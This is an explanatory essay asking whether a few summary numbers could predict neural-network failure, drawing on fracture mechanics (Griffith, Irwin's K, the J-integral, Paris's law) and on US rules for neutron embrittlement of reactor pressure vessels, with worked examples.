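# Can a Few Numbers Tell How Close a Neural Network Is to Failure? A Comparison with Fracture Mechanics

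## What a state variable is, and what features and circuits are

Fracture mechanics is the branch of engineering that predicts when a cracked part will break. To find out whether a cracked steel plate will hold, an engineer measures the crack, calculates a value from its size and the stress on the plate, and compares that value with a property of the steel measured on small laboratory samples. The calculation leaves out almost everything else about the steel, including how its grains lie, where its impurities are, and which atomic bonds will break first. It still works, within limits that engineers know fairly well.

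Neural networks also fail, and the people who build and regulate them want to predict when. Interpretability, the field that studies the inside of these networks, has mostly sought more detailed descriptions of them. Its basic units are features and circuits, which are numerous and specific to particular behaviors, and it offers no quantity that can be measured and compared with a limit. Whether such a quantity could exist, and what it would have to do to deserve trust, is an open question.

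### From molecules to a state variable

A liter of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full description would give each molecule's position and velocity, and would be out of date within a billionth of a second. But for a fixed amount of a simple gas in equilibrium, two numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to determine its other large-scale properties, including its density, its volume, and the heat needed to warm it by a degree. When the gas is thin enough, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and R a constant. Doubling T in a sealed rigid tank therefore doubles the pressure.

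State variables, such as temperature and pressure, are quantities that summarize a system's present condition well enough to predict what it will do next without knowing its history or any other detail. If someone heats and squeezes air, then returns it to 20 °C and ordinary pressure, it behaves exactly like air that stayed at that temperature and pressure.

Two numbers are enough only under certain conditions. Water at 100 °C and sea-level pressure may be all liquid, all steam, or a mixture, so describing it requires a third number, such as the fraction that has boiled. At high pressures, pV = nRT becomes inaccurate, and physicists have no single equation that is accurate for every substance under all conditions. A state variable is sufficient for certain predictions over a certain range, and calling something a state variable without naming the predictions or the range is nearly meaningless.

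### Load, resistance and damage

Predicting failure requires describing a system and also comparing its load with its resistance. Load is the demand on the system, and resistance is the most demand it can bear, in the same units. A rope that breaks at 10 kilonewtons and is holding 4 has a margin of 6 kilonewtons. A climber can learn little about that margin from the rope's age or number of frayed strands until somebody has converted that information into a strength in kilonewtons. In fracture mechanics, the load is the stress intensity factor, which engineers compute from the stress and the crack, and the resistance is the material's fracture toughness.

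A damage parameter is a state variable that tracks accumulated deterioration, together with a limit at which engineers expect failure. For example, as a solid material deteriorates, tiny voids and cracks open inside it and it loses stiffness and strength. *A review on data-driven constitutive laws for solids* (2024) describes the usual treatment, which condenses all of that loss into one internal variable, most often a single number d. In the simplest models, d runs from 0 for undamaged material to 1 for material that can carry no load, and the stiffness is (1 − d) times its original value. A bar whose stiffness has fallen from 200 to 150 gigapascals therefore has d = 0.25.

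Engineers cannot measure d directly, so they infer it from its effects. They also need a separate rule for how d grows, which they often assume in advance and then fit to data.

### Five tests

Five tests separate the few quantities that could support a prediction of failure from the many that merely correlate with it. None of the tests is unusual. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, asks for something similar to most of them in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

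A state variable is sufficient if two parts with the same value hold or fail alike, however much they differ in size, age or history. One can test this by comparing parts that match on the variable and differ in everything else. If their outcomes differ consistently, the variable is missing something that matters. For example, the temperature and pressure of boiling water don't determine how much of it has turned to steam.

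There must also be a limit, measured in the same units as the load by making things fail. ONR wants a suitable margin between the normal values of a reactor's safety parameters and the values at which safety functions are challenged, and that margin can't be calculated until both are known. When an operator cannot measure the variable of interest directly, ONR requires the substitute to have a known relationship with it, and a correlation observed once is not enough.

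Engineers can't burst a reactor vessel to find its limit, so they measure the limit on a sample that fits in the hand. That limit must then hold for a vessel weighing hundreds of tonnes. For new processes, ONR expects experiments to be sufficiently similar to the final design, and gives geometric, dynamic, kinetic and thermodynamic similarity as examples.

Every summary of this sort breaks down somewhere, so it needs a stated range of validity. *Assurance of validity of data and models*, the regulator ONR's guidance to its inspectors, tells them to check that a method has passed trials across the whole range in which the operator uses it, and to expect a justification for any extrapolation. It also warns them about cherry-picked data and methods tuned to fit, and notes that blind trials would help but engineers rarely carry them out.

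Finally, a value measured today is of limited use without a law of change, a rule for how the value changes with each flight, year of operation or step of training. ONR, for example, bases the frequency of inspection for civil structures partly on the time left before safety margins could be challenged, and that time is a guess unless one knows how fast the damage grows. If a quantity has a limit but no law of change, engineers can still use it to keep a bad part out of service, but not to decide when to inspect again.

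### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. The input, such as a sentence or a picture, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The lists that the layers produce are called activations. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

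A network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. A program runs the network on one example after another, measures the error in each output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to make a general language model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

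The weights are in some ways like the steel, and the activations like the stress in it, though the analogy is loose because stress doesn't compute anything. The weights stay the same from one input to the next unless someone trains the network further, while the activations change with each input. A summary number based on the weights might describe the condition of the network, and one based on the activations might describe what is happening during a single conversation.

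Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron, meaning one entry in the list, often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore uses a larger unit, the feature. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of some concept and also plays a causal role, so that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the corresponding behavior. Researchers mostly treat a feature as a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the projection, which measures how strongly the feature is present. In a two-entry example (real lists have thousands), activations (2, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8) give a projection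 of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network encodes far more features than its activations have dimensions by representing them as directions that are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Automatic methods have extracted millions of candidate features, though many of these may have no causal role.

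A circuit is a set of features or components together with the connections through which they produce a behavior. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. One head records, at each word, which word came before it. The other uses that record to find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and raises the probability that it will come next. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, a network with this circuit will favor "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

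A circuit explains how a network produces one behavior, often a single output token, but it doesn't provide a quantity that increases as the network gets closer to failure. A projection of the activations onto a direction has the right form for a state variable, because it is a single number that anyone with access to the activations can compute with little computation and track over time. Experiments would still have to establish a limit, the value at which the network fails.

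### What failure means for a network

A plate breaks once, but a network can keep answering questions after it gets one wrong. For most purposes, then, a network's failure has to be measured as the share of its outputs that are wrong, harmful or collapsed over a stated set of inputs. Collapsed output is degenerate text, such as one phrase repeated endlessly. The set of inputs matters as much as the rate, because a model that misses two in a hundred school arithmetic problems may miss most problems in a set taken from competitions. Failure can also be the loss of a capacity, such as the ability to keep learning from new data.

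Steel breaks at a certain load regardless of anyone's opinion, but people have to decide whether one harmful answer in ten thousand from a network is too many. A limit for a network therefore consists of the rate people have declared unacceptable and the measured value of the summary number at which the network reaches that rate.

A test score, the obvious candidate for that number, does badly on sufficiency. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can produce identical outputs on every test input while computing them quite differently, one by a method that generalizes and the other by a brittle shortcut. Their scores differ only when the inputs change. A score can also go out of date. If a model keeps changing after release, an evaluation describes an earlier version and gives less assurance as the weights change.

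### Why anyone wants such a number

In conventional engineering, an estimate of how close a system is to failure can serve as evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how such an argument typically splits a broad claim ("the aircraft control system is acceptably safe") into narrower ones about components and operating conditions, each supported by evidence. Much of that evidence is prediction. A reactor's operator cannot wait and see whether the vessel holds, so the operator calculates how close it would come to failure in the worst conditions the case allows for, and ONR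 wants the calculation method validated before it is used in a safety case. The British site license also requires the case to identify the conditions and limits for safe operation, which means identifying quantities to limit. Passing a test does not replace the calculation. ONR expects a finished pressure vessel to undergo a pressure test, but cautions against treating a pass as a significant argument that the vessel has no defects.

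Developers of the most capable AI models have also adopted the safety case, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues think the borrowing is superficial. They argue that most AI safety cases rest on the developer having tested the finished model and found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development and very little from successful test flights. They propose managing risk over a system's whole life. They do not ask for a summary number, and one would not replace that work, but it would allow a prediction that could be proved false before harm occurs, which present safety cases mostly lack.

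### Two answers that come too easily

Complexity alone does not rule out describing a network with a few numbers. A liter of air has billions of times as many molecules as the largest networks have weights, yet two numbers describe it. Steel is complicated too. A few numbers are enough if the remaining detail does not affect the outcome in question. In a gas it does not, because the molecules are interchangeable and their collisions erase the effect of where each one started.

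The fact that steel has a damage parameter also doesn't show that networks must have one. Steel has one because of how stress behaves near the tip of a crack, and some complicated things have no comparable property. For example, no small set of numbers measures how close a million-line payroll program is to paying someone the wrong amount. A single mistyped character can cause a wrong payment, while a program full of errors may run for years on inputs that never trigger them.

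Neural networks resemble both materials and programs. Training often spreads a behavior over many weights, which makes a network look like a material, but researchers also find small circuits with specific functions, which makes it look like a program. The resemblance may differ from one kind of failure to another. Some number could track the gradual loss of the ability to learn, even if no number can ever predict which history question a model will get wrong.

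## A crack in a steel plate: stress intensity and toughness

Before fracture mechanics, engineers checked a part's strength by comparing the highest stress in it with the stress at which a plain bar of the same material broke. Stress is force divided by the area that carries it, and one megapascal (MPa) is one newton per square millimeter. This comparison works for sound parts but fails badly for cracked ones. In *Linear Fracture Mechanics*, a guide for non-specialists, Pook traces the subject to brittle failures at loads too low to make the whole part yield, or stretch permanently. Such failures always start at a crack or flaw.

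### Griffith's energy balance

A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Britain, encountered this problem while studying scratches on machine parts. According to the elastic theory of his day, an ordinary scratch multiplied the local stress by two to six, and the factor depended on the scratch's shape but not its size. A scratch a ten-thousandth of an inch deep should therefore have weakened a shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper. But most published tests showed a loss of strength below 20 percent, and smaller scratches did less harm. Griffith checked the calculated stresses on a scratched iron wire and found them about right, so the error was in the rule that a part breaks when its highest stress reaches a fixed value.

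Griffith's *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (1920, usually cited as 1921) replaced that rule with an energy balance. A stretched sheet stores energy, as a spring does, and a crack releases some of it by unloading the material on either side. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics* pictures the unloaded material as two triangles along the crack's flanks, whose area grows with the square of the crack's length. Lengthening the crack also takes energy, because creating new surface means breaking the bonds between atoms, but this energy grows only in proportion to the crack's length.

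For a crack of length 2a in a wide sheet of unit thickness, the change in energy is

U = 4γa − πσ²a²/E

where σ is the stress on the sheet, E its stiffness, and γ the energy needed to create a unit area of surface. As a increases, U rises, reaches a peak and then falls. Before the peak, growth costs more energy than it releases, and the crack stays put. Beyond it, growth releases more than it costs, and the crack runs. The peak lies where the slope of U is zero, which gives the breaking stress:

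σ = √(2γE/πa)

Multiplying the breaking stress by √a should therefore give the same number for every crack in a material. Griffith tested this on glass bulbs and tubes, which he cracked, heated to remove leftover stresses, and burst by internal pressure. *The Griffith Paper* (Suo, 2016), a set of lecture notes, converts the results for the four bulbs into modern units. As the crack length increased from 3.8 to 22.6 millimeters, the breaking stress fell from 6.0 to 2.5 MPa, but the product stayed between 0.25 and 0.27 MPa·√m.

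Griffith's measurements confirm the size of the constant less well than they confirm that it stays the same across specimens. In his units the ten specimens averaged 239, and he predicted 266 from the stiffness of the glass and its surface energy, which he had measured on hot glass and extrapolated to room temperature. Suo remarks that Griffith made small errors in the elastic calculation. His printed formula has an extra factor in the denominator, Poisson's ratio (how much a material thins when stretched), which is about 0.25 for this glass. Without that factor, his measurements give a prediction of about 133. The glass was therefore nearly twice as strong as the energy balance predicts, and breaking it took about three times as much energy as his surface energy estimate implies.

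The gap is far wider in metals. George Irwin and Egon Orowan both noted that permanent deformation near the crack absorbs at least a thousand times as much energy as the new surface does, according to the handbook of AFGROW, a program for predicting crack growth. They kept Griffith's balance but replaced the surface energy with the total energy that a crack absorbs as it advances. Lecture notes on iMechanica, a website for researchers in mechanics, describe this as lumping the whole process of separation into one parameter, which has to be measured by experiment. Engineers could no longer use the theory to calculate strength from the bonds between atoms, but they could now apply it to steel. Knott (2015), in *Phenomena of rupture and flow in solids*, credits Griffith's paper with starting all later attempts to quantify the fracture strength of real materials.

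### One field around every crack tip

Energy balances are awkward to compute for real parts. In 1957 Irwin, then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, offered a more convenient description. Just ahead of a crack that a load is pulling open, the stress at a distance r from the tip is

stress = K/√(2πr)

The stress pattern near the crack tip is the same in a ship's hull and in a laboratory sample. The shape of the part, the length of the crack and the way the load acts change only K, the stress intensity factor, which scales the whole pattern up or down. Irwin's K also fits Griffith's energy balance, because the energy released per unit of new crack area in a thin sheet is K²/E.

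The formula is accurate only near the crack tip. For a crack 20 millimeters long in the middle of a very wide plate under 200 MPa, the exact stress a tenth of a millimeter ahead of the tip is 1,425 MPa, and the formula gives 1,414 MPa. At one millimeter, the exact stress is 480 MPa and the formula gives 447 MPa. At ten millimeters, the exact stress is 231 MPa and the formula gives 141 MPa, which is too inaccurate to use, because the stress that far from the tip depends on the rest of the plate.

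Irwin's *Analysis of Stresses and Strains Near the End of a Crack* described the stresses near the tip with two parameters, K and a uniform stress parallel to the crack. Engineers mostly ignored the uniform stress for decades, which explains some of the later problems with K.

### A worked example

For most cracked parts, K takes the form

K = Y × stress × √(π × crack length)

where Y is a plain number that depends on geometry. Suo (2014), in *Linear Elastic Fracture Mechanics*, gives 1.12 for a crack running in from the edge of a wide plate. For a crack in the middle of the plate Y is 1, with half the crack's length in the formula, and for a buried crack shaped like a coin it is about 0.64, with the coin's radius. Handbooks list Y for many other shapes, and a computer can work it out for the rest. When two loads act on the same crack their K values add, so an engineer can calculate separately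 the effect of, say, the weight of traffic and the stress that welding left in the plate.

Suppose an inspector finds a 10 millimeter (0.010 meter) crack at the edge of a wide steel plate under a stress of 200 MPa. Then K = 1.12 × 200 × √(π × 0.010), or about 39.7 MPa√m. The unit is MPa√m because K is a stress multiplied by the square root of a length. If the steel's toughness is 60 MPa√m, the crack will not run. At the same stress, it would run once it reached about 22.8 millimeters, the length at which K equals 60.

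The margin depends on whether the stress or the crack length changes. The stress could rise by about 51 percent, to 302 MPa, before the plate fractured. At the original stress, the crack could grow to 2.28 times its length, because K increases only with the square root of length. For the same reason, a 10 percent error in the stress changes K by 10 percent, but a 10 percent error in the crack length changes it by only about 5 percent.

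Suppose another plate of the same steel has a 40 millimeter edge crack and is under 100 MPa. The crack is four times as long and the stress is half as great, so K is again 39.7. Similitude is the claim that these two cracks are equally close to running, provided both plates are wide enough for Y to stay at 1.12. This is also why a laboratory can break a small sample and apply the result to a bridge.

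Sometimes the calculation doesn't require measuring a crack. Suo considers a fiber embedded in a brittle material that has shrunk around it while cooling. For a crack next to the fiber, K rises with the crack's length and then falls as the crack leaves the stressed region. The maximum K depends on the fiber's radius. If it is below the toughness, no crack of any length can grow. With typical values, this requires a radius below about 10 micrometers (0.01 millimeters).

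### Why the grains drop out

Irwin's formula gives an infinite stress at the crack tip, but steel yields before the stress gets that high. In the yielded zone, planes of atoms slip, voids open around impurities, and grains split. Engineers don't calculate these processes for a bridge, because the zone is small and an elastic field surrounds it.

The material and the forces that the surrounding metal exerts on the zone's edge determine what happens inside the zone. If the zone is small enough, its edge lies within a ring where Irwin's formula is accurate, far enough from the tip to avoid the yielding and close enough to avoid the influence of the plate's outer edges. In that ring, the stress pattern has a fixed shape, and K sets its amplitude. Two cracks in the same steel with the same K therefore have the same forces acting on their zones and, as Suo puts it, "the same fracture process."

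This works even if the fracture process is complicated, as long as the yielded zone is much smaller than the crack. The zone's radius is roughly (1/2π) × (K/yield stress)², where the yield stress is the stress at which the steel starts to stretch permanently. For the 10 millimeter crack in the example, with a yield stress of 1000 MPa, the radius is about 0.25 millimeters, which leaves room for the ring.

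Griffith faced a similar question about glass, which he believed to be full of tiny natural flaws. These flaws determined the strength of an uncracked rod but hardly affected his cracked bulbs. He calculated that even a flaw in the worst position, directly ahead of the crack and in line with it, would weaken the glass by less than 0.1 percent, because it would make a long crack only very slightly longer.

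A neural network has no obvious equivalent of the ring, so anyone who proposes a summary number for a network needs another reason to think the details left out can affect failure only through that number.

### Toughness comes from a test

The grains still matter, because they determine the toughness. Suo gives representative values of 1 MPa√m for glass and 100 for steel, but individual steels differ widely. For example, he lists a high-strength steel at 65 and a softer, tougher one at 180. Fracture mechanics cannot derive any of these numbers from the size of the grains or the strength of the bonds. Researchers have long simulated fracture atom by atom, but engineers rarely rely on the results. To measure toughness, they cut a sample, grow a sharp crack in it, load it until the crack runs, and calculate K at that moment.

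Toughness therefore summarizes the microstructure without explaining it. Engineers have to test a steel again if its composition or heat treatment changes, or if they want to use it at a much lower temperature. Some steels also lose toughness in service, so one test may not be valid for the life of a part.

The sample also has to be big enough for the ring to exist when the crack runs. The standard test that Suo describes requires the length of the crack and the thickness of the sample both to exceed

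2.5 × (toughness/yield stress)²

This is about 16 times the estimated radius of the yielded zone. For a steel with a yield stress of 1000 MPa and a toughness of 60 MPa√m, the minimum is 9 millimeters, and a sample that size fits in the hand. For a softer and tougher steel, with a yield stress of 400 MPa and a toughness of 200 MPa√m, the minimum is 0.625 meters, and few machines could break a sample that thick.

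The thickness rule exists because the metal near a crack in a thin sheet can contract through the sheet's thickness, while in a thick block the surrounding metal prevents this. Thin sheets usually give higher toughness values, so a value from a thick sample is the cautious choice. Toughness therefore depends on the part as well as the material, unless the sample is thick enough.

Cui, Cupertino-Malheiros and colleagues (2025), in *On the fracture mechanics validity of small scale tests*, define similitude the same way. A toughness measured on one sample applies to other objects only if it does not depend on the sample's shape or size. They examine the growing practice of breaking samples a few micrometers across inside electron microscopes. Such tests can show how a crack moves through a metal, but a first estimate suggests they give a usable toughness only for very brittle materials, such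 as ceramics, rock and cement.

### When the yielded zone is large

Many structural steels are so tough that much of the part yields before a crack runs. K then no longer describes the stress anywhere, and the usual replacement is the J-integral, which James Rice introduced in 1968. J generalizes the energy that a crack releases per unit of new area. Under a steadily rising load, a yielding metal follows the same curve of stress against stretch as a springy material whose curve is bent. The two differ only when the load falls, because the springy material returns to its original shape and the metal does not. As long as no part of the metal unloads much, one can therefore calculate the energy as if the metal were springy. When yielding is slight, J equals K²/E in a thin sheet.

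Suo (2010), in *Elastic plastic fracture mechanics*, uses a 1972 experiment by Begley and Landes to show that the method works even when much of the sample has yielded. In such tests, researchers plot load against stretch for similar samples with slightly different cracks, then calculate J from the gap between the curves.

Measuring toughness with J requires much smaller samples. Cui and colleagues give the minimum sample size as a multiple of J divided by the yield stress. A 1981 American standard set the multiple at 25, which many researchers still use. For the steel with a yield stress of 400 MPa and a toughness of 200 MPa√m, assuming a stiffness of 210,000 MPa, the minimum size is about 12 millimeters instead of 625.

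Cui and colleagues cite studies that put the multiple anywhere from 40 to 250, depending on the material and the sample. A center-cracked panel under tension may need 180, because yielding spreads across it early. Yet the most recent American standard requires only 10 when the crack grows steadily and 100 when it runs suddenly. For the same steel, those values mean samples of about 5 and 48 millimeters. The theory predicts that its validity has a limit and how that limit scales, but engineers have had to set the value by experiment, simulation and agreement.

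J also becomes invalid once a crack has grown far enough. The advancing crack leaves unloaded metal behind it, so the metal can no longer be treated as elastic. Lambert and Ernst, in *Fracture Mechanics Validity Limits*, give the usual limit as growth of 10 percent of the initial uncracked width. A modified version of J extends this to about 40 percent. They tested samples of aluminum and nickel alloys to find the point at which tearing gave way to general stretching, which was hard to locate in some samples. Beyond that point, none of the fracture parameters applies, and ordinary stress and strain describe the part better.

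### When one number is not enough

The same J can occur with different stresses at the crack tip, so J can mislead even where the calculation is sound. In a thick bar with a deep crack under bending, stiff metal surrounds the tip and resists its contraction. This puts the metal at the tip under tension in every direction, so it yields less easily and the stress rises to several times the yield stress. In a plate with a shallow crack under tension, yielding can spread to a free surface, which relieves the stress. Engineers call this a difference in constraint. Brittle fracture is more likely when the stress at the tip is high, so a plate with a shallow crack may survive a value of J that would break a deeply cracked bar of the same steel.

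O'Dowd and Shih (1991), in *Family of Crack-Tip Fields Characterized by a Triaxiality Parameter*, proposed a second number, Q, to account for this. They simulated the yielding around cracks in a range of shapes and found that the stress patterns fell onto one family of curves. J sets the size of the highly stressed region, and Q sets how high the stress there is compared with a high-constraint reference case. A Q of −1 means, roughly, that the stress ahead of the tip is one yield stress lower than in the reference case, or 400 MPa lower in a steel that yields at 400 MPa.

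Once Q is included, toughness is a curve rather than a single number. O'Dowd and Shih (1994) argue in *Two-Parameter Fracture Mechanics* that fully characterizing a material's resistance to fracture requires toughness values over a range of constraint. Measuring the curve takes more samples, in several shapes. To avoid the expense, a company can test only deeply cracked bars and apply their low toughness to everything, which is normally safe but may lead it to reject plates that would have held.

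Irwin's second parameter, the uniform stress parallel to the crack, also tracks constraint, but only while yielding is limited. O'Dowd and Shih point out that it loses its meaning once the whole cross-section has yielded. Karstensen (1996), in *Constraint Estimation Schemes in Fracture Mechanics*, compared this stress with Q in simulations and found that Q was more accurate for center-cracked panels at high deformation. Two-parameter descriptions also have a limited range of validity, though it is wider than that of K or J alone.

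### How fast a crack grows

The 10 millimeter crack in the example is safe today. Whether it is safe next year depends on fatigue, the slow growth of a crack under repeated loads too small to break the part at once. In the early 1960s Paul Paris and his colleagues found that the growth per load cycle depended on ΔK, the difference between the highest and lowest K in the cycle. Paris's law is

da/dN = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

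where da/dN is the growth in one cycle, and C and m are constants that come from tests on the material. Paris and Fazil Erdogan admitted in 1963 to some hesitation before drawing a straight line through their data. The law remains a fit to experiments, and nobody has derived C and m from the grains.

Suppose that the stress on the example plate rises from zero to 200 MPa and back in each cycle, and that m = 3 and C = 10⁻¹¹, round figures typical of steel (with growth in meters and ΔK in MPa√m). At 10 millimeters the crack grows by about 0.63 micrometers per cycle. Growth speeds up as the crack lengthens, and it takes about 10,800 cycles to reach 22.8 millimeters, when the crack spreads suddenly. An engineer who wants at least two chances to find the crack would inspect the plate about every 5,000 cycles. The aerospace industry uses this approach in damage tolerance, the practice of designing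 aircraft to fly safely with cracks in them. *Irwin's Stress Intensity Factor* (2000), a historical review, describes K as the cornerstone of damage tolerance.

The law holds for intermediate values of ΔK. Below a threshold value, long cracks hardly grow, and as K approaches the toughness they grow faster than the law predicts. The constants also depend on temperature, the surroundings and the average stress. Because of the power m, errors in the stress matter more than they do for sudden fracture. With m = 3, a stress 10 percent higher than the engineer assumed makes the crack grow about a third faster.

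A crack's growth rate also depends on its loading history. One heavy overload can leave compressed metal around the tip that slows the crack for many cycles, so two cracks with the same ΔK can grow at different rates. Overloads can also push the yielding outside the range where K applies. *Limitations of small-scale yielding for fatigue crack growth* (Marques, Borges and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple check that compares the elastic part of the crack's opening with the total. Under this check, K is safe to use when the elastic part is more than 75 percent of the total. In the paper's simulations, even a high-strength titanium alloy fell below that threshold when the cracks were longest and after overloads.

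Short cracks are a more awkward problem for Paris's law. Cracks only a few grains long often grow much faster than it predicts, sometimes even below the threshold at which a long crack would stop. Such a crack is not much longer than its yielded zone, so the ring that justified using K is missing. In the discussion under iMechanica's *Linear elastic fracture mechanics*, Suo writes that the K field is then not valid anywhere in the sample. Short cracks also lack the strip of stretched metal along a long crack's flanks, which keeps the faces closed for part of each cycle and slows growth.

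This matters because most of a fatigue life passes while the crack is small. With the same constants, a crack that starts at 1 millimeter takes about 80,000 cycles to cause failure, and about 56,000 of those pass before it reaches 5 millimeters. If the early growth is faster than the law predicts, the law overestimates the longest stage of the life, which is dangerous because the part could fail sooner than expected. Engineers often avoid the problem by assuming that a new part already contains the longest crack that inspection could miss, and by not counting the time that such a crack would take to form.

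### K on the five tests

K alone is enough to predict how a long, sharp crack behaves when there is little yielding around it, as Griffith's bulbs demonstrated early on. It fails most clearly when constraint is low or the crack is short. In both cases, parts with equal K or J behave differently because conditions at the crack tip depend on more than that single number. K also fails for fatigue after an overload, since it depends on the load and the crack but does not account for how earlier loading changed the metal around the tip.

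The limit is K's most convincing success because laboratories measure it by breaking samples. It has the same units as the stress intensity, so 39.7 can be compared directly with 60. Applying a limit measured on a sample to a structure requires matching the material, temperature and constraint, and using a large enough sample. Under those conditions, both a physical argument and a record of use support the principle.

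K has an unusually clear range of validity. An engineer can calculate the radius of the yielded zone from K and the yield stress, and use it to judge whether the theory should hold for a particular plate. This check will not catch every case where the theory fails, and its factor of 2.5 is a convention, but it can show that a plate is outside the range before a prediction goes wrong.

K partly meets the requirement for a law of change. Paris's law is good enough to schedule inspections of long cracks under regular loads, but it needs corrections for nearly everything else. It describes only how the load on the crack tip grows, and assumes that the steel's toughness stays at the value measured in the laboratory.

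## Reactor steel under neutron damage: one reference temperature

A nuclear reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel cylinder that holds the core and its cooling water, becomes more brittle as it absorbs neutrons from the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summarizes this loss of toughness in one number, the reference temperature, and compares it with a limit. The reference temperature is a damage parameter with a formula for how it rises over decades.

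### From displaced atoms to a temperature

The steel in pressure vessels is brittle when cold and tough when warm. To find where the change happens, engineers use the Charpy test, in which they break small notched bars with a swinging hammer at a range of temperatures and record how much energy each bar absorbs. Cold bars snap and absorb little energy, while warm ones bend and tear. Engineers track the change by the temperature at which a bar absorbs 30 foot-pounds (41 joules).

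Fast neutrons, with energies above one million electron volts, knock atoms in the steel out of position. Most of the displaced atoms soon settle back into the crystal, but some of the gaps and stray atoms remain and gather into clusters. The neutrons also help copper, an impurity in many older vessels, collect into tiny particles. The clusters and particles make it harder for planes of atoms to slip past one another, which is how steel yields. This hardens the steel, so the stress at a crack tip can rise higher before yielding relieves it. The steel can then break in a brittle way at temperatures where it would have torn slowly when new.

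Engineers summarize this damage with one reference temperature instead of listing the size and position of every cluster. They assume that toughness rises with temperature along a curve of fixed shape, and the reference temperature sets where that curve sits on the temperature scale. If neutrons raise the reference temperature from 0 to 200 °F, the steel at 300 °F has the toughness it used to have at 100 °F.

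Reactors normally run well above the dangerous temperature range. Cooling water enters a pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, at around 545 °F. The worst threat is an accident called pressurized thermal shock, in which cold water floods the vessel while the pressure stays high or returns. The inner surface cools and tries to shrink, but the hot steel behind it resists, creating tension that pulls open any crack at the surface. K rises just as the cold reduces the steel's toughness. The emergency cooling systems could not be relied on if the vessel broke, because they are not designed for that failure.

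### The formula in the rule

The American limits are in 10 CFR 50.61, *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*. The reference temperature must not exceed 270 °F (132 °C) for plates, forgings and axial welds, which run along the length of the vessel, or 300 °F (149 °C) for circumferential welds, which run around it. One reason for the difference is that pressure puts about twice as much stress on a cylinder's wall around the circumference as along the length, so a crack in an axial weld has a higher K.

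For each weld, plate and forging near the core, the operator calculates

reference temperature = initial value + margin + shift

The initial value describes the steel before any neutrons reached it. The shift is the rise that neutrons cause:

shift = chemistry factor × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

Here f is the fluence, the number of fast neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter, in units of 10¹⁹. The logarithm is base 10. The chemistry factor comes from tables of copper and nickel content. The operator uses the fluence expected on the day the reactor's license expires.

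The margin covers uncertainty:

margin = 2 × √(σU² + σΔ²)

where σU is the standard deviation of the initial value and σΔ that of the shift.

An axial weld with 0.25 percent copper and 0.60 percent nickel has a chemistry factor of 176 °F. If nobody measured its initial reference temperature, the rule supplies −56 °F for several common types of weld, with a σU of 17 °F. For welds σΔ is 28 °F, so the margin is about 66 °F. At f = 2 the shift is 209 °F and the reference temperature is 219 °F. At f = 6 the shift is 253 °F and the reference temperature is 262 °F, only 8 °F below the 270 °F limit. The weld would reach the limit at about f = 7.8.

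Copper matters more than time in this example. Tripling the fluence adds 43 °F, whereas the same weld with 0.05 percent copper would be at only 107 °F at f = 6. An operator with no usable information about the weld's chemistry has to assume 0.35 percent copper and 1.0 percent nickel, which raises the estimate to 333 °F by f = 2.

The NRC calls the 270 °F limit a screening criterion. A plant needs specific justification to run beyond it, but a vessel that reaches it is not about to break. An operator who expects to cross the limit must first take reasonable steps to reduce the neutrons reaching the wall, for example by rearranging the fuel. If that is not enough, the operator must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the crossing. The rule also allows the operator to anneal the vessel, heating it to recover some of the lost toughness, and then recalculate the reference temperature.

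### A limit that depends on the cracks

The reference temperature describes the steel but not the cracks in it. A vessel with a high reference temperature and no cracks is safer than a less brittle one with a long crack, so a limit on the reference temperature alone depends on an assumption about which cracks exist.

The NRC came to regard its original assumptions as too pessimistic, and in 2010 it adopted a voluntary alternative. *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* (10 CFR 50.61a) relaxes the limits on embrittlement, but only for operators who inspect the vessel and show that its flaws are no more numerous or larger than the rule's tables allow. If the flaws exceed the table limits, the operator has to show by calculation that the expected frequency of a crack running through the wall is below one in a million per reactor per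 year.

### Samples in the vessel

When a plant is built, the operator places capsules inside the vessel containing test bars of its own steel and weld metal, because bars cannot be cut from the wall of a working vessel. The capsules usually sit closer to the core than the wall does, so the bars collect neutrons faster and reach a given level of damage before the wall does. Every so often the operator removes a capsule, breaks the bars, and compares the measured shift in reference temperature with the calculated one.

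These measurements can raise or lower the official reference temperature. If they pass credibility tests, the operator must use them to calculate a chemistry factor for that particular steel, and σΔ for welds is then halved to 14 °F. In the example, if the samples confirmed the tabulated chemistry factor, this would cut the margin from 66 to 44 °F and put the weld's reference temperature at 241 °F at f = 6.

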